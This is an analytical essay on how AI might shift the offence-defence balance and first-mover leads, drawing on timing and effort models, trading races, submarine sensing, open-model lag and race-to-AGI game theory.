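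An invented example shows how AI could change this share. The attacker's renewal interval is 12 months, with 9 for research and design and 3 for building. The defender's response time is 6 months, with 2 for research and design and 4 for deployment. If AI makes research and design ten times faster for both, the attacker's renewal interval falls to 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 months and the defender's response time falls to 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 months. The share reaches 100 per cent, although the defender has the same AI and responds faster than before.

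Now suppose the attacker needs 3 months of thinking and 9 of building, while the defender needs 4 of thinking and 2 of deployment. The share again starts at 50 per cent. The same speed-up cuts the attacker's total to 9.3 months and the defender's to 2.4, and the share falls to about 26 per cent.

| Speed of thinking, both sides | Share if the attacker mostly thinks | Share if the attacker mostly builds |
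|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times faster | 67% | 38% |
| 5 times faster | 92% | 29% |
| 10 times faster | 100% | 26% |
| Instant | 100% | 22% |

The share rises if thinking takes up a larger fraction of the attacker's time than of the defender's. Finding and exploiting software flaws is nearly all thinking, for example, while defenders also have to get patches installed. Airborne radar was closer to the opposite case, because the Allies had to build new sets and fit them to aircraft, while Dönitz could order his U-boats to stay submerged.

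If AI made every stage ten times faster, including building and deployment, the share would stay at 50 per cent, but each lead would last about 18 days instead of six months. Spam may come closest to this, because spammers and mail providers both work almost entirely in software. Shorter leads matter most to an attacker who needs a long, uninterrupted one. Germany took about six weeks to defeat France in 1940. It might have failed if its lead had come in 18-day stretches, with 18 days between them in which the French had an answer.

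The formula gives a countered measure no value, but most measures in the historical cases kept some of their advantage. If a countered measure keeps 30 per cent of its effect, an attacker with a 50 per cent share still gets 65 per cent of the full effect on average. The formula also applies only if the defender waits for the first attack. American engineers had done much of the work on their torpedo decoy before the Germans fired an acoustic torpedo, and AI might help defenders prepare like this more often.

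### When both sides put in more effort

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the amount of effort on each side rather than its timing. It treats better AI tools as extra investment, since a tool that finds software flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the effort spent looking for them.

In their model of software flaws, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker ends up with an average of

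*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

secret flaws. Take a program with ten flaws and suppose both sides find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 secret flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5, but if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Equal improvements in the two sides' tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can concentrate troops at a few points, while the defender does not know where the attack will come and has to spread out. In their illustration, the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs to outnumber the defender two to one to break through. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender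 has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources. Cost was one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier.

The defender gains the late advantage only if it can cover every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship under missile attack can do this. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one missile, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let one through on average, and 100 fired at 100 let ten through. To keep that number from growing with the size of the attack, the ship would need to fill the air around it with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might manage it because they can hover and coordinate their movements, but this is uncertain.

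Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

The model has only one round, which is its main weakness for questions of timing. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not examined this in depth. In the model's software case, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, if both sides found all ten flaws, the attacker would have no secret ones left, but all ten would still work on any unpatched computer.

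### Defences that attackers can wear down

A repaired flaw in that model stays repaired. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's AI can make existing defences less effective, for example by learning to evade a system that detects intruders. Simplified, its formula is

odds of a breach = odds without AI × attack strength ÷ (1 + defence quality × amount of defence)

The attacker's AI strengthens the attack and lowers the quality of the defender's AI. Suppose the chance of a breach is 10 per cent when neither side has AI. The defender then deploys four units of AI with a quality of 1, and the attacker's AI doubles the strength of the attack and halves that quality. The chance of a breach is now 6.9 per cent, so the defender is still better off than when neither side had AI. If the quality had stayed at 1, the chance would have been 4.3 per cent. At the lower quality, the defender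 would need eight units instead of four to reach 4.3 per cent.

As a result, equal growth on both sides can help the defender first and the attacker later, the reverse of what Garfinkel and Dafoe found. Suppose both sides have *x* units of AI, attack strength is the square root of 1 + *x*, and defence quality is 1 ÷ (1 + *x*/4). The chance of a breach falls from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent when each side has four units, then rises to 10.5 per cent at 20 units and 19 per cent at 100. It rises because the defender's quality times its amount of AI can never exceed 4, while the attack keeps getting stronger. The formula for quality is a type used in the paper, but the square root is invented, and a different choice could remove the reversal.

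The two models differ because they make opposite assumptions about whether a defence lasts. Repairing a flaw fits the first model better, while recognising suspicious behaviour fits the second. An organisation needs to do both, so neither model fully describes its position.

*The Adversarial Discount* also considers how many entry points a defender has to watch, such as email accounts, laptops and cloud servers. The paper's ratio *R* favours the defender when it is below 1. Suppose *R* is 0.2 with one entry point, and the defender has a fixed amount of attention to divide. Before either side has invested, ten entry points would raise *R* to 2 if a warning at one did nothing to protect the others. *R* would be 0.36 if each warning were half as useful elsewhere as where it arose, and 0.2 if each were equally useful everywhere.

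Organisations could also share warnings. The paper predicts that they will share too few, because each would receive only part of the benefit from sharing. It also predicts that they will spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other targets.

The model does not include a separate delay for deployment. Each side moves steadily towards its best response to the other, and under the paper's assumptions the contest settles at the same point wherever it starts. A defender who begins late suffers more breaches along the way but ends up in the same position as one who began early.

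### When capability accumulates

In a third model, the starting position can decide the outcome. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies attacks on banks and other firms that use AI agents. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System, the American central bank, but the views are their own.

In their model, the attacker's capability grows in proportion to its size, and a more capable attacker finds new ways to do irreversible harm. The defender closes these off at a constant rate, and each one closed also gives the attacker less reason to become more capable. If the defender starts far enough ahead, the attacker's capability shrinks and the danger disappears, but if the attacker does, new dangers appear faster than the defender can remove them and the total grows without limit. In their illustrative figures, the defender removes 0.3 units of danger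 per period and each unit of attacker capability adds 0.5, so the defender loses ground whenever the attacker's capability is above 0.6.

This conflicts with the single settling point in *The Adversarial Discount*, where rising costs and diminishing returns eventually stop the attacker from investing more. Nagaraj and Lee assume no such limit on an attacker who gets ahead. Which assumption is more realistic depends partly on whether AI speeds up AI research.

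Nagaraj and Lee also compare the cost of detecting attacks with the cost of making them impossible. Detection has to keep up with the attacker. If the attacker's capability grows at a rate *g*, and the defender discounts future costs at a rate *r*, the total cost of keeping up is

*k* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

where *k* is the cost per year at the start. With *k* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, keeping up costs 5 if the attacker does not improve. It costs 8 if the attacker improves by 3.75 per cent a year and 50 at 9 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, no finite budget is enough. By contrast, a firm that takes away an AI agent's power to make payments pays once, however capable attackers become. But a bank cannot protect itself by removing every agent's and employee's power to make payments, so it will still need some detection.

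The model keeps the price of detection constant and does not let the defender's capability grow separately, so it does not fully represent AI that speeds up both sides. If AI also made detection cheaper at a rate *f*, the total cost would be *k* ÷ (*r* − *g* + *f*). If *f* equaled *g*, the cost would stay at 5 however fast the attacker improved. The high cost of detection therefore depends on the assumption, made without evidence, that attackers improve faster than defenders' tools get cheaper.

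Defenders who all use the same AI may also have monitors that miss the same attacks. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, 100 monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are only about as accurate as five independent ones. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If each side found five of ten flaws at random, the attacker would know of 2.5 on average that the defender had missed, but none if both found the same five. Widespread use of a few AI models could therefore make repairing flaws more effective and monitoring less so.

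### Faster trading, unchanged profits

None of these three models uses numbers from a real contest. Financial markets provide some measurements of what happens when every competitor gets faster, though most of the speedup came from faster computers and communication links rather than modern AI.

Two investments, ES and SPY, follow the same American share index, so their prices should move together. When ES rises, there is a brief gap before SPY catches up. A trader whose program reacts first can sell ES and buy SPY for a nearly certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), as summarised by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that the median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each gap stayed about the same.

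The gaps closed nearly 14 times faster without becoming less profitable, because faster trading did not change how far apart the prices moved. The first trader to act took the whole profit, whether the gap would have lasted 97 milliseconds or 7. In the earlier example of the two air forces, by contrast, the gain was proportional to the length of the lead. Computer break-ins can follow either pattern. An intruder who needs an hour to copy a company's files loses nothing if the company patches the flaw after a day instead of a month, but one who wants to read its email every day loses weeks of access.

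A later study of races between traders on the London Stock Exchange found that the average race lasted 79 microseconds and earned the winner about £2 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). There were about 71,000 races a day in the shares of 350 large British companies, so the winners together made roughly £140,000 a day. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both the wins and the losses, so the leading firms were often beating one another.

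The winners profit by trading at out-of-date prices before other traders can change them. This costs other investors about 5 pence for every £1,000 traded. An exchange could stop the races by changing its rules, which Aquilina and colleagues estimate would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The slower traders would not need to become faster, just as a U-boat that stayed submerged did not need a better radar receiver.

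The trading results fit the case where every stage speeds up equally, so each lead is shorter but the average advantage does not change. They are weaker evidence about contests with a slow physical stage. Traders also mostly race for the same profits using the same methods, which is closer to imitation than to countermeasures.

### Submarines that serve for decades

A navy's slow stages can last longer than a period of rapid scientific progress. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, but the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected by the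 time that submarine retired.

The scenario speeds up only one side's research, but giving submarine designers the same AI might not help them much. In an invented example, each new sensing method takes 20 years to research and 5 to deploy, while the opposing navy needs 5 years to design a quieter submarine and 15 to replace enough of its fleet. The navy therefore has no answer to the newest method 80 per cent of the time. If AI makes research and design ten times faster for both sides, a new method arrives every 7 years, but the navy still takes 15.5 years to respond, so it would always be at least two methods behind. If it could instead respond with decoys or new patrol areas in two years, it would have no answer only 29 per cent of the time.

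Submarine detection may also improve much less than the sensors themselves. If magnetometers normally became twice as sensitive every ten years, a century of progress would make them about 1,000 times as sensitive but extend their range only about tenfold, because magnetic signals fade so quickly with distance. Somebody would then have to build the sensors and spread them across the ocean.

Pruet and colleagues chose submarines partly because three NATO countries and Russia rely on them for nuclear deterrence. They also point to superconductors, materials that are extremely sensitive to the magnetic effect of a metal hull. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be more practical at sea. AI has shown promise in the search for them, but as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

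Experts disagreed widely about how much AI would speed up science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down, because better predictions from a wrong theory might lead researchers to keep it longer. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in the submarine scenario. Pruet and colleagues thought the case for a large speed-up was getting stronger, but found very few measurements of it. AI has since found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. But researchers can test many ideas in cryptography on a computer, whereas a new submarine sensor also needs trials at sea.

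Governments' beliefs about how quickly they can respond could matter before any new sensor works. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack first or escalate a crisis if it thinks it has time to answer an opponent's AI-based advance. A government that expected its submarines to become easy to find years before it could replace them would have more reason to do either, even if its forecast was wrong.

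## Whether a first mover with AI could outrun every response

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation warned a US Senate committee that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce "a decisive wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy computers that it could carry out "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike" (Washington Times, 2025). He also asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

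The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, in which one actor's lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That actor would need only one lead long enough to prevent a reply, even if others could have countered it given more time. The average length of past leads therefore can't show whether a first mover with AI could outrun every response.

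Weisiger doubts that AI would give anyone such a lead over a capable opponent. Each side in a war learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose, and would suffer losses even when it won. An AI might have identified the German attack through the Ardennes as the best available gamble, but the attack could still have failed. On the battlefield, troops can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". A newly deployed AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

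Unpredictability limits what a planner gains by outguessing the enemy, but it offers much less protection against weapons that work even when expected. In the earlier example of the two roads, the defender could cap the attacker's gains only because his guards were effective. Weisiger's argument likewise depends on opponents finding countermeasures that work, and his main example is Ukraine, where the two sides have similar technology. He accepts that AI would widen the gap between modern armed forces and those unprepared for modern war.

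### Many new measures at once

A first mover might introduce measures faster than the opponent could counter them. Suppose its AI produces 12 effective measures a year and the opponent's engineers can counter eight. Four will be unanswered after one year and 12 after three, even if each countermeasure takes only a few weeks to develop. The backlog will keep growing only if the opponent cannot expand its own effort, the old measures stay useful, and each measure needs a separate countermeasure.

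A single countermeasure can often work against several different measures. Staying submerged hid U-boats from radar on every wavelength, and a net can stop a drone that nobody can jam. An opponent facing many new measures at once would have good reason to look for broad countermeasures like these, although they can have serious drawbacks, as staying submerged did for the U-boats.

Production also limits a first mover. Weisiger expects that in a war between major powers, firepower would quickly destroy any weapon system, so an army that used advanced AI would depend on constant replacements. Having more designs would not provide more replacements. If a factory that can make 1,200 drones a month divided its output equally among twelve designs, it would make at most 100 of each, and changing its production lines would reduce the total.

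In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) similarly argues that general AI could bring military surprise only after someone had integrated it with weapons or infrastructure. Hacking largely avoids this limit because copying an exploit takes almost no effort. A flood of new measures is therefore most plausible in computer security and least plausible where each measure needs its own hardware.

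### A strike at the opponent's ability to respond

A first mover could instead attack the laboratories, factories and communications that the opponent needs to develop a countermeasure. To succeed, it would have to find the important targets without alerting the opponent, disable nearly all of them at once, and leave the opponent no other way to retaliate.

Mitre's example meets just part of the last condition, because it disables only a retaliatory cyber strike. A country with nuclear weapons could still use them. Weisiger points out that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and that a single successful launch could do intolerable damage. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent.

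A simple calculation supports him. If an opponent has 100 launchers and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling them all is 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of disabling all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher. Some of the launchers would be on submarines, which are particularly hard to find.

This assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. If they all depend on the same software to receive orders, one flaw might disable every launcher. Weisiger answers that states keep critical systems physically separate from outside networks, and that an AI would have no reliable way to reach them. However, the Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached an isolated plant on removable drives. Stuxnet was useful even though it destroyed only some of the centrifuges, but an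 attack on a nuclear arsenal that left a few weapons working could be a disaster for the attacker. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real system without risking discovery.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Even against those countries, Weisiger notes, winning battles may not bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He also doubts that AI propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests.

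These political limits are a bigger obstacle to complete world domination than to smaller aims. A first mover that wanted only to delay a rival's AI programme might need to disable a few large data centres, but not to govern anyone. The main deterrent would then be the risk of escalation.

### AI that improves AI

The lead could also widen on its own if better AI made AI research faster. For that to happen, the speed-up would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements, and rivals would have to be slow to copy the results or start the same process themselves.

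A lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one four months behind the other. If capability doubles every eight months, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's model is four times as capable. Whether this gap prevents a response depends on the task. A four-month-old model may be good enough to design a decoy, but it could miss software flaws that only the newer model can find.

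AI has already increased the output of AI researchers, though by less than some headline figures suggest. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A company's overall progress may speed up by less than that, because researchers also need computer chips to run their experiments.

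### Growth that rivals can copy but not jam

A country with a lead in AI might use it to grow rich instead of attacking anyone. Rivals could not counter that growth by jamming, but they could copy the technology or obstruct the growth with embargoes and sabotage. In the past, copying usually worked. Britain, for example, lost its industrial lead despite efforts to keep its machinery from spreading.

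*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when an AI lead would instead keep growing. Sytsma models a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The spread of knowledge and the follower's investment counteract these effects.

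When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the core of the model is two equations:

change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *β* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *ρ* × quality gap + *d* × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms of the ratio between the two economies. If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up further progress enough to outrun imitation, and the lead grows. If it is negative, the quality gap would close by itself. The deployment gap would too, since Sytsma always makes *d* negative. But the two gaps can still sustain each other if

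*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *d*

Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that their product is 0.04 and each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other did not affect it. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the lead grows even though AI is not accelerating its own improvement. In practice, the leader may run short of hardware as it expands, and the outcome then depends more on how much of its income it spends on chips and data centres.

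Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, the gap was still growing at the end, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

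These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. The table uses that fraction to estimate how many runs had self-reinforcing progress. The last column shows the results when the follower uses the stronger of the two responses he modeled. That response starts when the leader is five times as rich as the follower, and it combines limits on the leader's hardware with measures to slow the leader's AI progress.

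| | Runs, estimated | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share | Median time | Prevented by a strong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress reinforces itself | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% | About 10 years | 12% |
| AI progress does not reinforce itself | 1,500 | 82 | 5% | About 14.5 years | 93% |

The result therefore depends mainly on whether *a* is positive and stays positive. Sytsma derived the highest value in its range by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the gain remains unavailable to rivals. Each run keeps *a* fixed for 20 years. If a rival automated its own research a few months later, much of the reason for a high value of *a* would disappear.

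The follower's response also requires some control over the leader's suppliers, which a poorer country may not have. In the self-reinforcing cases, a strong response that began early prevented about 25 per cent of the hundredfold gaps, roughly twice as many as one that began at the fivefold gap. The 93 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can deploy it reliably. His model leaves out alliances and other countries. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he stresses that the model tracks gaps in income, not military power. A follower with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack even if it became relatively poor. But if the leader were 100 times as rich and spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income, and the follower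 could hardly hope to match its production.

### How far behind the followers are

The best current evidence on imitation comes from comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Analysts take the best open model's score and check how long ago a closed model first reached it.

How far open models lag depends on the test. *Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) found that on one overall index the gap had been shrinking since mid-2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero on 3 December. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the gap had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind.

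Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a Mozilla study that compared Chinese open models with the best American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Restrictions on American chip exports have therefore not prevented Chinese developers from following within months, though they may have lengthened the gap.

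Benchmark scores can exaggerate how far a follower has caught up. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, though, the paper judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its rapid growth. It also warns against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period.

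The leading American companies are closer to one another. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

Companies have also caught up with each other's rates of progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the same index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. The data are sparse, but this looks more like one company adopting another's method after a delay than like a lead that accelerates its own growth.

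A gap of three to seven months is shorter than many of the historical leads, but longer than Germany needed to defeat France. Whoever held the lead would still have to turn the better model into something that affected the war within that time. Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the real lead may be longer. A country that copied a model's abilities would also need the computers to run it. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run ten times as many copies.

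### Faster progress in pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then train it further to improve its reasoning and performance on other tasks. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

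The record covers 13 models and measures log-perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after.

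On this curve, a three-month delay leaves a follower's models about 0.04 behind at the new rate, compared with about 0.006 at the old rate.

AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a change, but so could a delayed catch-up. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, progress should slow again when the accumulated improvements run out. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, too short a time to distinguish the two explanations.

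The measure also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from training after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

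Broader indices do not show the same break. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four broader measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which several companies now make.

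On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies' figures are hard to compare directly because the scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into pieces. So although the pretraining data are good evidence that OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2026, they do not show that its lead over rivals grew.

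### How the expected lead affects the race

Governments will decide how fast to develop AI before they know how long a lead would last. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND report, models that decision. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first country to develop general AI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, the added risk of disaster reduces what each receives by *c*. A country that keeps a steady pace while the other accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first.

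If the other country is keeping a steady pace, accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 10. The left side is 15, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with an expected 60, although they would have had 70 if neither had accelerated.

Now suppose imitation and countermeasures let the second country receive 70 instead of 40. The left side falls to 7.5, and a country no longer gains by accelerating alone. But it will still accelerate if it expects the other to. The two countries therefore need both a reason to hold back and a way to verify that the other is doing so. Weisiger's claim that first-mover advantages are modest would reduce the pressure to race only if both governments believed it.

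Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which general AI could arrive in any round. They keep the original numbers and assume fixed strategies. If general AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.6 more than accelerating alone in each round before general AI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn at least 5 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as general AI seems closer, unless governments come to expect a smaller prize for being first or a greater risk from haste.

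The model assumes that the first mover gains an advantage, so it can't show whether opponents would find a countermeasure in time. It also assumes that exactly one country develops general AI and that both countries agree on the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second mover might even do better by learning from the first one's work. Current AI developers do learn from one another, but the prospect of catching up later would do little to reassure a country that expected a rival to strike during a lead of a few months.
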